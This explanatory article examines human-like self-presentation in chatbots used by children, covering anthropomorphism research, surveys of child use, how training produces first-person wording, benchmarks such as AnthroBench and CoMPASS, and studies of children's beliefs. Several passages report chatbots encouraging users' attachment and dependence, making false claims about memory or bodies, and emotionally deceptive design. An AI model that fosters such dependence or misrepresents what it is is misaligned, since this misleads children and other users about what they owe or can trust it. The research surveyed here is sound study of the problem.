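# Human-like self-presentation in chatbots for children and learners: risks, evidence and design

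## What it means for a chatbot to seem like someone

A chatbot is a computer program that carries on a conversation in text or speech. Most of the chatbots children use today run on large language models, which learn how to continue a text plausibly by training on enormous amounts of human writing. Much of their output is in the first person. A chatbot asked for help with an essay may reply that it is happy to help, thinks the opening is strong and wants to hear how the test goes. Human-like self-presentation includes this first-person language, as well as the names, voices and claims to have feelings that make a product seem like someone. Researchers, teachers and regulators disagree about how much it matters when the user is a child.

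Suppose an eleven-year-old has typed that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5. One tutoring program might reply:

> "I can see what you did there! I think you added the bottom numbers as well as the top ones. I'd love you to try cutting both fractions into sixths first. I'll be here when you've got an answer."

Another might reply:

> "The answer 2/5 comes from adding the bottom numbers as well as the top ones. The next step is to cut both fractions into sixths. This program will check the new answer."

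The two replies contain the same mathematics but differ in their self-descriptions, which are any statements in a system's output about what that system is, thinks, feels, wants or does. The first reply uses first-person self-descriptions, or I-statements, while the second uses function-based phrasing, which describes what a product does without presenting it as a person.

Critics of the first reply worry that it invites a child to treat a product as someone who thinks and cares, and so to believe it too readily or grow attached to it. England's product safety standards for AI in schools tend to support this view. Defenders answer that "I think" is ordinary grammar, that warmth keeps a discouraged learner going, and that children know they are typing to a machine. Some people on both sides suspect that the wording matters less than whether the product offers open-ended chat, in which user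 and system can exchange turns on any subject for as long as the user likes, or a task-bounded interaction, which has a set task with a defined start, scope and end.

### The cue and the belief

Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human traits, such as thoughts, feelings or intentions, to something that is not human. People make this attribution, and a product invites it through anthropomorphic cues, which are features such as a name, a voice or the word "I". *I Am the One and Only, Your Cyber BFF* (Cheng, DeVrio and colleagues, 2024) makes this distinction by calling a system's outputs anthropomorphic when people perceive them as human-like. The paper notes that someone can perceive a stone as human-like without the stone being human.

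A child can see human-like cues in a chatbot without believing it is someone, or believe it is someone without those cues. One child might read "I'd love you to try" fifty times and treat it as decoration, like the greeting on a cash machine. Another might decide that a tutor that never uses the first person is in a bad mood. Counting the I-statements in a product's output therefore doesn't show what children believe about it. Researchers have to ask the children, and they need experiments to find out whether a particular cue produces a particular belief. The best-controlled experiments on the pronoun "I" used adults.

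The belief itself has at least two parts. Attributed agency is a user's belief that the system thinks and decides for itself. Attributed experience is the belief that it can feel, for example, happy, hurt or lonely. A child could hold one belief without the other, for example by thinking that the tutor chooses the next question but would not mind being switched off.

Some cues also imply more about the system than others. Cheng and colleagues put "please" and "you're welcome", which a developer might reasonably want, at the mild end, and contrast them with outputs in which a system claims to have eaten pizza or to have a child. The cases in between are hard to sort, because language is a human product and there is no obvious non-human way to write a sentence. In the fractions reply, "I think" is a self-description, but it also tells the pupil that the diagnosis might be wrong. The function-based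 version drops it and sounds more certain. A careful editor would replace it with "probably", but even that may sound human, since Cheng and colleagues note that people sometimes hear an expression of uncertainty as human wavering and sometimes as machine-like objectivity.

Disclosure, the most common remedy, has a similar problem. Cheng and colleagues quote a chatbot's reply that happiness, "for an AI like me", is not what it is for a human. The reply discloses that the speaker is an AI, but it also implies that the AI has an identity and has looked inward to make the comparison.

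### Three meanings of "agency"

People who object to I-statements often say that such statements imply agency. "Agency" has at least three meanings here, and the objection depends on which one is meant.

In one sense, agency is the pursuit of a goal over several steps, which implies nothing about an inner life. Software sold as an "AI agent" does this routinely in 2026. Given a fault to fix in a program, it will search the files, edit one, run the tests and try something else if they fail. When a tutor's output includes "I'll keep an eye on your fractions this week", the sentence is true if the product stores a record of mistakes and schedules more fraction questions, and false if nothing happens after the window closes. Anyone with access to the product can check. If the sentence is false, the danger is overtrust, which means relying on a system more than its reliability warrants. The pupil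 may stop keeping track of mistakes, believing that the tutor is doing so. Function-based phrasing can also misdescribe agency. For example, "This system generates suggestions" omits the actions of an agent that can also log in and submit the homework.

Agency can also mean having wants, intentions or feelings of one's own. "I'd love you to try" implies this kind of agency, which nobody can check by looking up the product's features. Philosophers and scientists disagree about whether any such system could have feelings, but the sentence is a problem either way, because a language model can produce it whether or not there is any feeling behind it. Cheng and colleagues argue that a remark which seems friendly or genuine from a person becomes hollow and deceptive from a system that has no commitment or intent behind it. Such a remark could mislead a child about what they owe the chatbot more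 than about how reliable it is. The child might think it unkind to close the app, for example, or believe that a secret is safe with something that seems to care.

Agency can also mean responsibility, or being the one who answers for what was done. "I decided to take a mark off" and "Sorry, that was my fault" both suggest that complaints should go to the tutor, which cannot pay compensation or lose its job. The company that built it and the school that bought it can be held to account, but a family that blames the chatbot may never complain to either. Cheng and colleagues list this among the risks, drawing on work from the early 1990s about people who assign moral responsibility to computer systems.

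Sundar and Nass (2000), in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, gave all their participants the same computer session, but told some that they were dealing with the computer and others that they were dealing with the programmers who wrote the software. The two groups responded differently, which would be unlikely if people had the programmers in mind all along. The study did not examine blame or involve children, so it supports only the modest claim that people using a computer easily forget the people behind it.

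Cheng and colleagues avoid the word "agentic" because it might suggest that AI systems have human-like agency, but the software industry routinely uses it to describe products. Anyone writing a rule against implying agency must therefore specify which meaning they intend, because a literal reading would stop the makers of an agent from accurately describing what it does.

### Why people respond to programs as if to people

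In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published a program named ELIZA, whose best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. It scanned the user's sentence for a keyword, matched the surrounding words to a pattern, swapped "my" for "your" and put the result into a ready-made reply. Given "I am worried about my exam", a program of this kind can return "How long have you been worried about your exam?" When it found no keyword, it used a stock phrase such as "Please go on". Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room so that she could use it in private. People's readiness to read understanding into a program's output is now called the ELIZA effect. Most of ELIZA's replies were about the user rather than itself, so removing a chatbot's I-statements may not remove the effect.

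From the 1990s, Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford studied the same tendency in the laboratory. In their best-known experiment, people worked with a computer and then rated its performance. They gave kinder ratings when the computer itself asked the questions than when a second computer or a paper form did, much as people are gentler when they criticise someone to their face. This line of research is called "computers are social actors". In a 2000 review of it, Nass and Moon described people being polite to computers, returning favours to them, and rating programmes as better when they watched them on a "specialist" television set.

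Nass and Moon explained these responses as mindless. People have practised social habits so often that a few cues can trigger them, without any belief about the machine. Nass and Moon rejected anthropomorphism as an explanation because participants knew that a computer did not warrant the courtesy. If they are right, a child who types "thank you" to a tutor is showing good manners, and we can infer very little from this about what the child believes. The habit also has limits. Adults who think a person is typing a scripted program's replies do much more to build a relationship than adults who know they are talking with a program.

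People sometimes credit a thing with a mind, and some people do so more than others. In 2007 the psychologists Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo proposed a three-factor theory to explain this variation, which mindless habit does not explain. One factor is knowledge. People know from the inside only what it is like to be human, so they use that as a template for whatever else they meet. Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*, an account of Epley's research, describes how a feature such as eyes or a voice can prompt people to use this template. A reply that begins "I think" plausibly does the same, though the theory alone does not show how strong the effect is.

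Another factor is the wish to predict and understand. Waytz, in *Making Meaning by Seeing Human*, traces this wish to the older idea of effectance motivation, the desire to deal effectively with one's surroundings by controlling and making sense of them. When a chatbot tutor praises one answer and questions a nearly identical one, a pupil can cope with it more easily by supposing that it wants something. The remaining factor is the wish for company. People who lack human connection should be more likely to see a thing as a person. On this account, whether a tutor seems like someone depends partly on the child, even when the tutor's wording is the same.

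### How many children use chatbots, and for what

Recent surveys differ in the ages they cover and the questions they ask, but in most of them a majority of children have used a chatbot. The latest is *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), from Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator. The British charity Internet Matters ran an earlier survey for *Me, myself and AI* (2025). Surveys in the United States include *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), by McClain, Anderson and colleagues for the Pew Research Center, and the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026). Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, published *Talking to machines*, and Children of the Digital Age published *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026), which includes its sample and main figures.

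| Survey | Sample and date | Have used a chatbot | For learning | For company or support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, as given by Children of the Digital Age | 2,004 UK children aged 8–17, August–September 2026 | 81% of internet users, in the past six months | 53% of users, schoolwork | 9% of users, company or someone to talk to |
| eSafety | 1,950 Australian children aged 10–17, February–March 2026 | 78% an assistant, 8% a companion | 91% of users, information, learning or similar | 22% of users, to chat about feelings or challenges |
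| Youth AI Safety Institute | 1,211 US children aged 9–17, published October 2026 | 65%, in their free time | – | – |
| McClain and colleagues | 1,458 US teenagers aged 13–17, September–October 2025 | 64% | 54% of all teenagers, schoolwork | 12% of all teenagers, emotional support or advice |
| Internet Matters | 1,000 UK children aged 9–17, April–May 2025 | 64% | 42% of users, schoolwork | 6% of users, because they wanted a friend |

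The most popular chatbots officially require users to be 13, yet the Youth AI Safety Institute found that 36% of nine-year-olds and 55% of eleven-year-olds had used one. According to a Bengali-language report by bdnews24.com (2026) on the autumn Ofcom survey, 35% of child users use chatbots every day and 82% use them every week.

Survey results depend heavily on how the question is worded. In May, Ofcom's *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026) put the share of 8-to-17-year-olds using AI at 56%, far below the 81% Ofcom reported in November for chatbot use among children who go online. Some of that gap may be growth, but the two figures do not establish a trend. Findings about companionship are just as sensitive to wording. Pew's figure for emotional support is 12%, whereas NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that most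 children say they use chatbots for homework and when they are stressed, lonely or anxious. NPR's measure is broader, because a child can turn to a chatbot while anxious without getting emotional support from it.

Few children in the Australian survey had tried a companion chatbot, which is one designed or used mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support. But half of the children who had used an assistant, the kind of chatbot that companies present as a tool for tasks and information, had used it for personal or social reasons, such as getting advice about what to do in a situation. In the Ofcom survey, according to bdnews24.com, just over a third of 13-to-17-year-olds had done role play with a chatbot, a category that included asking it to act like a person. Those teenagers requested the human-like behaviour themselves, so it is not clear that it deceived them.

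Internet Matters found that 35% of child users said talking to a chatbot feels like talking to a friend, the figure campaigners quote most. In a Vodafone poll of British 11-to-16-year-olds, reported in The Star's *Third of children who use AI chatbots* (2026), 31% of users described the technology as like a friend. Neither result shows that a third of children believe the chatbot *is* a friend, because "like a friend" could describe either an easy tone or a parasocial relationship, a one-sided bond with a figure that does not reciprocate. Only 11% of teenage users and 15% of users aged 9 to 12 told the Youth AI Safety Institute that they enjoy AI "a lot", which is less enthusiasm than the friendship figures might suggest.

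Of the children Internet Matters classed as vulnerable, 50% said that talking to a chatbot feels like talking to a friend. These children receive special educational needs support, have an education, health and care plan, or have a physical or mental health condition that requires professional help. Among the chatbot users in this group, 23% said they talk to chatbots because they have no one else to speak to, compared with 12% of child users overall. Epley and colleagues' theory predicts this pattern for people who lack company, but the survey is weak evidence for it. The 50% figure is based on roughly 130 children, so it has a margin of error of eight or nine percentage points either way. The vulnerable children were also nearly three times as likely as the others to have used character.ai, a service built around companion-style characters, so some of the difference may come from the products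 rather than the children.

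## How a chatbot comes to describe itself as an agent

Chatbots differ in how human-like they seem partly because their makers make different choices at several stages. Designers wrote the playful personalities of older voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa by hand (Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues, 2024, *All Too Human?*). A tutor that runs on a large language model can produce "I'd love you to try cutting both fractions into sixths first" without a programmer writing it. The sentence results from the model's training on human writing, its dialogue format, its further training on preferred answers, hidden instructions and a chat window. The company whose name is on the tutor may control only the instructions and the chat window.

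### From human writing to one character

In the first stage of training, called pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word in human writing, and people often write about themselves. Akbulut and colleagues cite a 2022 analysis in which a fifth of the dialogues from common training sources mentioned things that would seem human-like coming from an AI, such as crying at a film or laughing at a joke.

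At this stage the model has no settled "I". It continues a complaint to a railway company as an angry passenger, and a diary as the diarist. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, describes this as learning to simulate many characters. In this account, later training selects one of these characters, the Assistant, and refines it, so a chatbot's user is dealing with something like a character in a story. Developers can change the mix of characters by filtering the training text or adding to it, and the paper recommends adding good examples of AI characters. Removing the first person would mean discarding a great deal of ordinary writing, including nearly all dialogue.

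In the dialogue format, developers lay out a conversation as a transcript, with markers showing where the user's and assistant's turns start. Whatever a pupil types goes into the user's turn, and the model continues the transcript from the start of the assistant's turn. In transcripts of people talking, each speaker says "I" and calls the other "you", so the model is likely to do the same even before anyone trains it to be friendly. A developer can use the same model without this format. A worksheet program, for example, could have the model fill in two boxes headed "error" and "next step" and show the pupil only those boxes.

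Developers then train the model on judgements of its answers. In a common version, people compare two candidate answers, a second model learns to predict which one they will prefer, and the chatbot is trained to produce answers that the second model scores highly. If people comparing two replies about fractions usually pick the friendlier one, the chatbot becomes friendlier. Akbulut and colleagues warn that human-like cues can enter this way even when developers are aiming for something else, such as helpfulness. Developers can also use the method to discourage such cues. *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* (DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) mentions four rules that another team wrote for a dialogue system in 2022, which barred it from claiming to have a body, to have relationships, to have opinions or emotions, or to be human.

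Some companies also train their chatbots to have a particular character. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short version of the theory for general readers, confirms that the company trains Claude to be conversational and to respond warmly. The company has only loose control over the result. Claude once promised Anthropic staff that it would bring them snacks in person, wearing a blazer and tie, which is probably not something anyone trained it to do. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes the shaping of character as "more of an art than a science", and reports patterns of activity inside a model that control its traits and might allow finer adjustment. A forum post, *LLMs roleplay characters*, argues that the other major developers asked for something cheerful, friendly and helpful, left the model to infer what kind of person acts that way, and ended up with a character that always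 talks in a customer-service voice.

A chatbot can also move away from its usual assistant character during a conversation. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment that tracked a model's internal activity and found that this happened in response to messages that pressed the model to reflect on its own nature, and to messages in which emotionally vulnerable users confided in it. A child sends both kinds of message if she tells a chatbot tutor that she has no friends and then asks whether it ever gets lonely.

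### What the product adds

A company that rents a model from a larger developer usually can't retrain it, but it can write the system prompt, a block of instructions that the model receives before the conversation and that users don't normally see. In *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro two different system prompts, one asking for frequent human-like behaviour and the other for very little. The first version showed more of this behaviour than the unprompted model in every category they measured, and the second showed substantially less. A tutoring company could therefore reduce its product's human-like self-descriptions without the developer's help, although characters set by a system prompt tend to fade as a conversation goes on.

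The most plainly deliberate cues come from the interface. Akbulut and colleagues list the name, the human voice and the virtual body, along with emojis and the "typing" icon borrowed from private messaging. The icon suggests that a person is typing, but the delay is caused by computation. Developers can replace the icon with a progress bar, or rename a chatbot from "Pip" to "Fractions practice", without changing the model.

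Memory is a less visible feature that saves notes from earlier sessions and feeds the relevant ones back to the model. A chatbot tutor can then output "I remember you found this hard on Tuesday", which may be accurate. Whether "I'm getting to know how you learn" is accurate depends on internal workings that the pupil never sees and that the developers sometimes haven't examined.

In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026) describe Lita, a companion chatbot they built with the character of a child of upper-primary-school age. They ran it for about a month with nine colleagues, all adult IT consultants. Lita's memory had three layers: facts about each user, a picture of each user's habits, and a first-person record of how Lita itself was changing. In the last two layers, a new observation should have strengthened any earlier one that matched it. But the matching test split sentences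 at the spaces between words, and the Japanese entries had none, so nothing ever matched. The store of users' habits discarded 73.6% of its observations.

The participants didn't recognise the fault. They rated Lita's memory of past conversations at about two-thirds of the scale, which was fair because the layer that stored facts worked. But they also rated its understanding of their interests at the midpoint, although the layer responsible for this had never accumulated anything. They were more sceptical of the grander claims, and only one of the nine agreed that Lita felt itself changing and growing through its conversations. The participants were all IT consultants, so the study can't show how a ten-year-old would rate such claims. It does show why users of any age are badly placed to check them, since they can see whether a chatbot recalls a fact but not whether it is learning anything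 about them. Ikeda and Ishikawa recommend that developers report what a memory has accumulated instead of assuming that it works.

### Nineteen kinds of wording

These layers can produce many kinds of human-like wording besides "I think". DeVrio and colleagues collected 395 chatbot outputs that somebody had publicly described as human-like or harmful, drawing on 50 news stories, social media posts and research articles. At least two researchers marked anything in each output that a reader might take as human-like, and the group sorted the results into 19 types. The examples in the table are invented lines that a children's tutor might produce.

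| Type of expression | What the wording suggests | Example from a tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | It thinks, understands or remembers | "I've been thinking about your answer." |
| Self-assessment | It can judge its own abilities | "I'm not very good at explaining triangles." |
| Self-awareness and identity | It has a self | "I'm Pip, your maths helper." |
| Self-comparison | It knows how it differs from others | "I don't get tired like you do." |
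| Personality | It has character traits | "I'm a very patient tutor." |
| Perspectives | It has opinions and preferences | "Fractions are my favourite." |
| Relationships | It has social bonds | "We make a great team!" |
| Reciprocation | It returns what the user offers | "You like dogs? Me too!" |
| Pretence and authenticity | Its words may or may not match its inner state | "I'm not just saying that." |
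| Emotions | It feels | "I'm so happy you got that one!" |
| Intention | It has aims and plans | "I'll try to explain it better." |
| Morality | It can tell right from wrong | "Copying your friend's answers would be wrong." |
| Conventionality | It follows social rules | "I'm not allowed to give you the answer." |
| Agreeableness or its opposite | It complies or resists | "Of course! Thanks for asking." |
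| Vulnerability | It can be hurt | "Please don't be cross with me." |
| Right to privacy | It has secrets of its own | "That's private, I'm afraid." |
| Anticipation, recall and change | It lives through time | "I can't wait for tomorrow's lesson." |
| Embodiment | It has a body | "I had pizza for lunch as well." |
| Deliberate manipulation of language | It chooses its style | "Hmm... sooo close!" |

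DeVrio and colleagues also offer five "lenses" for spotting such wording: whether a text suggests inner states, a social position, a physical existence, autonomy or skill in communicating. One sentence often suggests several of these. For example, "I can't wait for tomorrow's lesson" implies an emotion, a sense of time and a relationship with the pupil.

Several of the examples contain no "I", "me" or "my", so a developer who searched for those words would miss "We make a great team!" and "Hmm... sooo close!" The disclosure "for an AI like me" is a cue, and denials can be too. DeVrio and colleagues include "I'm just a language model!" and a chatbot's statements that it can't eat or sit down.

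A chatbot's claims to have a body may matter most when they are most plausible. When a chatbot suggested brunch, one user in the collection pointed out that it was an AI. DeVrio and colleagues suspect that people will be slower to reject claims that fit a digital device, such as one chatbot's story of watching a developer through a laptop's webcam. By that reasoning, a pupil working on a tablet with a camera should find "I saw you frowning" easier to believe than a claim about eating pizza.

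The taxonomy shows what can happen but gives little indication of how often. Fifteen of its 50 sources concern a single product, Microsoft's Bing Chat, and people are more likely to post screenshots of striking replies than dull ones. The researchers also relied on their own reading of the outputs and didn't test which ones lead users to think a chatbot has a mind. All the material is in English. Other teams have categorised human-like behaviour differently. *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* (2026) lists 17 behaviours and *Not What, But How* (2026) lists nine cues, so a claim that one chatbot is more human-like than another depends on which list the tester used.

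### Counting the behaviours

Ibrahim and colleagues set out to measure frequency, with a test named AnthroBench that they released in February 2025. It covers 14 behaviours in four categories:

- Personhood claims include sentience, a personal history, personal relationships and first-person pronouns.
- Expressions of internal states include desires, emotions and agency.
- Claims of physical embodiment include having a body, moving it and sensing with it.
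- Relationship-building behaviours include empathy, validation (affirming the user's feelings or opinions), relatability and explicit mention of a friendship or romance with the user.

Ibrahim and colleagues define agency as the capacity to set goals and act on them deliberately, so their internal-states category mixes pursuing goals with claiming to have feelings.

The team wrote 120 opening messages to draw out the behaviours, 30 for each category, such as "What was your favourite thing to do as a child?" A language model rewrote each message to suit eight scenarios, two in each of four settings: friendship, life coaching, career development and general planning. That produced 960 openings. A copy of Gemini 1.5 Pro then played the user and kept each conversation going for five turns, so each chatbot tested produced 4,800 replies. Three other models, one each from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI,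 acted as judges. Each judge checked each reply three times for each of 13 behaviours, which comes to 561,600 verdicts per chatbot. A behaviour counted as present when at least two of the three judges found it. Human raters checked a sample of 924 exchanges, and the judges agreed with them about as well as the raters agreed with one another.

The remaining behaviour, first-person pronouns, needed no judge, because a program can search for "I", "my", "we" and similar words. Ibrahim and colleagues also published versions of their charts without the pronouns, which were so common that they could hide rarer and possibly more serious behaviours. On a combined chart, a tutor that used "I" in every message and twice claimed to be lonely would look much like one that never mentioned loneliness. A word search can also mislead because it picks up the "I" in a poem or model letter that the user asked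 for.

The study tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, all 2024 models that have since been superseded, so the scores don't describe current chatbots. All four had similar profiles, with relationship-building the most common category of human-like behaviour and first-person pronouns second. Only validation and first-person pronouns appeared in more than half of every chatbot's messages. Human-like behaviour was most frequent in conversations about friendship and life coaching. The opening messages were designed to elicit such behaviour, so the figures don't show how often it occurs in ordinary homework help. They aren't an upper limit either, because the simulated users never pushed hard.

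For nine of the 14 behaviours in the test, at least half of the first appearances came after the opening reply, so a reviewer who types one question into a children's tutor and reads one answer would miss them. Ibrahim and colleagues also found that human-like behaviour was more likely in a reply if the previous reply had contained it, especially for the rarer claims about feelings and bodies. They suggest that such remarks may set a pattern for the conversation. Another possible explanation is that the simulated user stayed on the subject that had prompted the first remark.

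To check whether the counts matched people's impressions, the team asked 1,101 adults to chat for 10 to 20 minutes with one of the two specially prompted versions of Gemini. On average, participants rated the more human-like version 4 out of 5 for human-likeness and the other 3.25. The versions differed in all four categories, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the pronoun, and no children took part.

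Singh and colleagues tested more recent systems, eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI that consumers could use for free in April 2026. Their benchmark, CoMPASS, tests whether a chatbot accepts or resists a user's growing attachment to it. Another AI model plays one of four adult characters, such as a recently widowed retiree. Over up to 12 turns, the character increasingly treats the chatbot as a person, grows fond of it, comes to depend on it, or does all three. In a control condition, the character does none of these. Two AI judges score each reply from 0, for keeping a boundary, to 3, for actively encouraging the user. Across 800 conversations, six of the eight models encouraged the user significantly more when the character did all three than in the control condition.

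The size of that effect is uncertain because the judges reached opposite conclusions on 10 of the 24 comparisons planned in advance, though they agreed on how the models ranked. Models from the same company scored much more like each other than like those of other companies, which suggests that training choices, rather than model size, explain the differences. This evidence is limited to two models per company, but it fits the account of training above. Singh and colleagues deliberately left out child characters because judges might hold a chatbot to a different standard with a minor. CoMPASS scores responses to pressure, while AnthroBench counts kinds of wording, so comparing them can't show whether self-descriptions have become more or less human-like since 2024.

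### Why developers keep the first person

According to Geo.tv (2026), Anthropic says that training makes chatbots human-like by default and that developers do not deliberately program this. In its own summary, Anthropic is more guarded and allows "some truth" to the idea that developers train for it. Luria (2025), by contrast, argues in *AI Chatbots Are Emotionally Deceptive by Design* that the emotional deception is a design choice.

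The default account explains convincingly where the wording comes from, but much less convincingly why it is still there. People often write about their bodies and childhoods, yet when Ibrahim and colleagues looked closely at GPT-4o and Mistral Large, claims about bodies were the rarest category and relationship-building was the most common. They suggest that developers' training suppresses talk of family and childhood while amplifying friendliness. If that is right, developers already remove the human-like wording they consider embarrassing, and "I'd love you to try" remains because they find it acceptable or useful.

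One argument for making a chatbot human-like is that people already know how to talk to other people, so they have less to learn. DeVrio and colleagues trace this reasoning to research on robots, and also list commercial motives, such as winning users' trust to keep them engaged. Ibrahim and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, call first-person pronouns "relatively innocuous" and note that they may improve the experience in some settings. They are more worried about expressions of confidence, which may lead to over-reliance, and expressions of empathy and attachment, which may foster dependence. Their defence of first-person pronouns therefore applies much better to "I think you added the bottom numbers" than to "I'd love you to try".

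Critics reply that companies may benefit when users depend on chatbots. In *Robert*, a University of Michigan article, Hindi (2025) quotes what Lionel Robert, a professor there, told the New York Times for its December 2025 piece on why chatbots use "I": "Dependence is problematic. On the other hand, it's good for business." The remark identifies an incentive but doesn't show that any company acted on it. Sherry Turkle, a professor at MIT, bases her objection on interviews with users. *Maybe Chatbots Shouldn’t Get to Say ‘I’ or ‘Me’*, an MIT News note on her October 2026 interview with Wired, reports that she saw human-like chatbots become "dangerously enmeshed" with people.

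The persona theory gives developers a different reason to doubt that banning the pronoun would achieve much. If a model always writes as some character, it still does so when it calls itself "this system". That character is perhaps the ship's computer from a science-fiction film, and a child might enjoy its company too. Anthropic sells a chatbot with a warm character and has a stake in the theory, but some critics of the industry also have concerns beyond the pronoun. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) objects to the conversational format itself and calls for more systems that don't converse.

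In *Should an AI tutor for kids say "I"?*, Hills and Henkel (2026) ask whether the word "I" is a risk factor for unhealthy relationships between children and AI. The argument that conversation is convenient is weaker for a tutor than for a general assistant. A general assistant has to handle requests its makers didn't foresee, and conversation suits that. A fractions tutor has a known set of tasks, so its maker could show the error, the worked step and the next question on the screen without presenting them as someone's words.

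## What children of different ages think a talking machine is

Psychologists usually ask children short yes/no questions to find out what they think a chatbot is. "Does it think for itself?" and "Does it choose to do things?" measure attributed agency, while "Does it have feelings?" measures attributed experience. A "yes" means little on its own, because a six-year-old might also say yes about a calculator, or about anything a friendly adult asks about. Better studies ask the same questions about a person or another machine and compare the answers.

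A 2021 study by Girouard-Hallam, Streble and Danovitch examined how children aged 6 to 10 regard a voice assistant, a device that answers spoken questions. Radesky, Bragg and Hiniker, in *Risks and Consequences of Children’s Use of Social AI*, report that 46% of the children believed it could think, 65% that it could be a friend, 41% that they could trust it with a secret and 48% that it would be good to spend time with when lonely. At least about a fifth of the children therefore believed it could be a friend without believing it could think. Children also call teddy bears friends, so a child saying that the assistant can be a friend is weak evidence that the child thinks it has a mind.

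### Not alive, but able to think

Langer, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Children's susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence*, tested 37 children aged 6 to 10 over video calls. The children heard about a "SmartBot" and a human teacher, Ms. Shelby, who could both write and make pictures. They watched an experimenter type a request and the SmartBot produce a story about outer space. Then they answered eight yes/no questions about each of the two.

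Thirty-five of the 37 children said the SmartBot was not alive, but 18 said it could think for itself, 18 that it could make decisions and 19 that it chose to do things. At least 16 must therefore have believed both that it was not alive and that it could think for itself. Only eight said it had feelings.

The comparison with the teacher is less reliable. On average the children said yes to 43% of the agency questions about the SmartBot and 46% of those about Ms. Shelby, and Langer and colleagues conclude that children credited the two with similar agency. But a teacher does think and make decisions, so a score of 46% for her suggests that many children misunderstood the questions or didn't know what to say about a woman they had met only in a story. One of the four agency questions, whether the SmartBot or teacher always gives correct information, is about reliability, and "no" is the correct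 answer for a teacher. The children did distinguish between the two on experience, with 26% for the SmartBot and 54% for Ms. Shelby, but 54% is also strangely low for a human, since the questions included whether she is alive.

A larger study found the same combination of beliefs with more familiar machines. Flanagan, Wong and Kushnir (2023), in *The minds of machines*, interviewed 127 children aged 4 to 11, nearly all at a science museum or a laboratory in a small city in the north-eastern United States. The children watched short videos of Alexa (Amazon's voice assistant), Roomba (a disc-shaped robot vacuum cleaner) and Nao (a small robot with a head, arms and legs). When a child said a machine could think, or feel pain, the interviewer asked whether it did so a little bit, a medium amount or a lot, which gave a score from 0 to 3.

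Children gave Alexa an average score of 1.06 for mental abilities, such as thinking and knowing good from bad. This was close to the humanoid robot Nao's 1.19 and well above the Roomba vacuum cleaner's 0.66, although the mix of questions behind the score varied between machines. Yet on a scale from 0 (a lot like a computer) to 5 (a lot like a person), the same children placed Alexa at 1.07, about the same as Roomba's 0.95. Neither Alexa nor Roomba looks like a person, so Alexa's ability to talk probably explains why children rated its mental abilities higher, but the researchers did not test speech separately from the other differences between the two.

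Flanagan and colleagues also examined which answers tended to go together, and the results complicate the division between agency and experience. Children's answers about whether Alexa could get upset or have feelings went with their answers about thinking, not with those about bodily experiences such as hunger and pain. In an article from Duke University, Flanagan says of the children that "they think the Alexa has mental abilities" and emotions as well. Some children apparently imagine a talking machine as a mind without a body, which can be sad but not hungry. A child who rejects a chatbot tutor's "I had pizza for lunch" may therefore still accept "I'm so happy you got that one!"

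The interviewers described a machine doing what it was programmed to do and asked the children whether it had to do this or could have chosen otherwise. For Alexa, 58% said it could have chosen otherwise. When told that Alexa had said something that made a person cry, 79% said it could have chosen not to, though only 24% thought it had upset the person on purpose. Children who thought a machine had more mental abilities were more likely to say it could have avoided the harm.

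In *Exploring children's exposure to voice assistants and their ontological conceptualizations*, Festerling, Siraj and Malmberg (2022) compared how children aged 7 to 11 think of nine kinds of thing. They recruited American parents online, and each parent filled in part of the survey and passed the rest to a child. For each of 15 statements, such as "Tick the ones that are alive", the child saw pictures of the nine kinds of thing and ticked those that fitted. Five statements concerned biology, five intelligence (such as calculating, learning and remembering) and five psychology (feelings, empathy, pain, guilt and making decisions). The table gives average scores out of 5 for 143 children.

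| Kind of thing | Biology | Intelligence | Psychology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 3.73 | 2.91 | 3.83 |
| Cats | 3.32 | 1.07 | 2.48 |
| Humanoid robots | 0.52 | 2.01 | 0.85 |
| Voice assistants | 0.28 | 1.87 | 0.78 |
| Smartphones | 0.32 | 2.48 | 0.62 |
| Desktop computers | 0.20 | 2.11 | 0.46 |
| Dolls | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.45 |

In Festerling and colleagues' tick-box questionnaire, children rated voice assistants as more intelligent than cats but as having much less of an inner life. The assistants did not stand out from other electronics, and smartphones scored higher on intelligence. The absolute scores deserve little weight. Humans scored only 2.91 for intelligence, so children were leaving boxes empty that they should have ticked. Unsure children can also skip a tick box, whereas they are pressed to answer a yes/no question. This may be one reason why voice assistants seem to have less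 of a mind in the questionnaire than in the interviews. Nobody watched the children answer, and 137 of the 280 responses were discarded because they failed checks such as a minimum completion time.

### Five-year-olds and a chatbot red panda

The children in these three studies judged machines from a demonstration, a video or a picture. In *Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot*, Kim, Chin and colleagues (2025) instead had 23 children aged 5 and 6 talk with a chatbot. The chatbot, Fluffo, was a red panda with an animated face and a voice, and ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. Each child made up stories with Fluffo, with a parent and finally with both together, for up to ten minutes at a time. The children then answered yes/no questions about what Fluffo and their parent could do.

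| Questions about | Fluffo, out of 5 | Parent, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing, hearing and other senses | 4.00 | 4.95 |
| Emotions | 3.57 | 4.86 |
| Pretending, joking and imagining | 3.71 | 4.57 |
| Understanding and learning | 4.44 | 4.85 |

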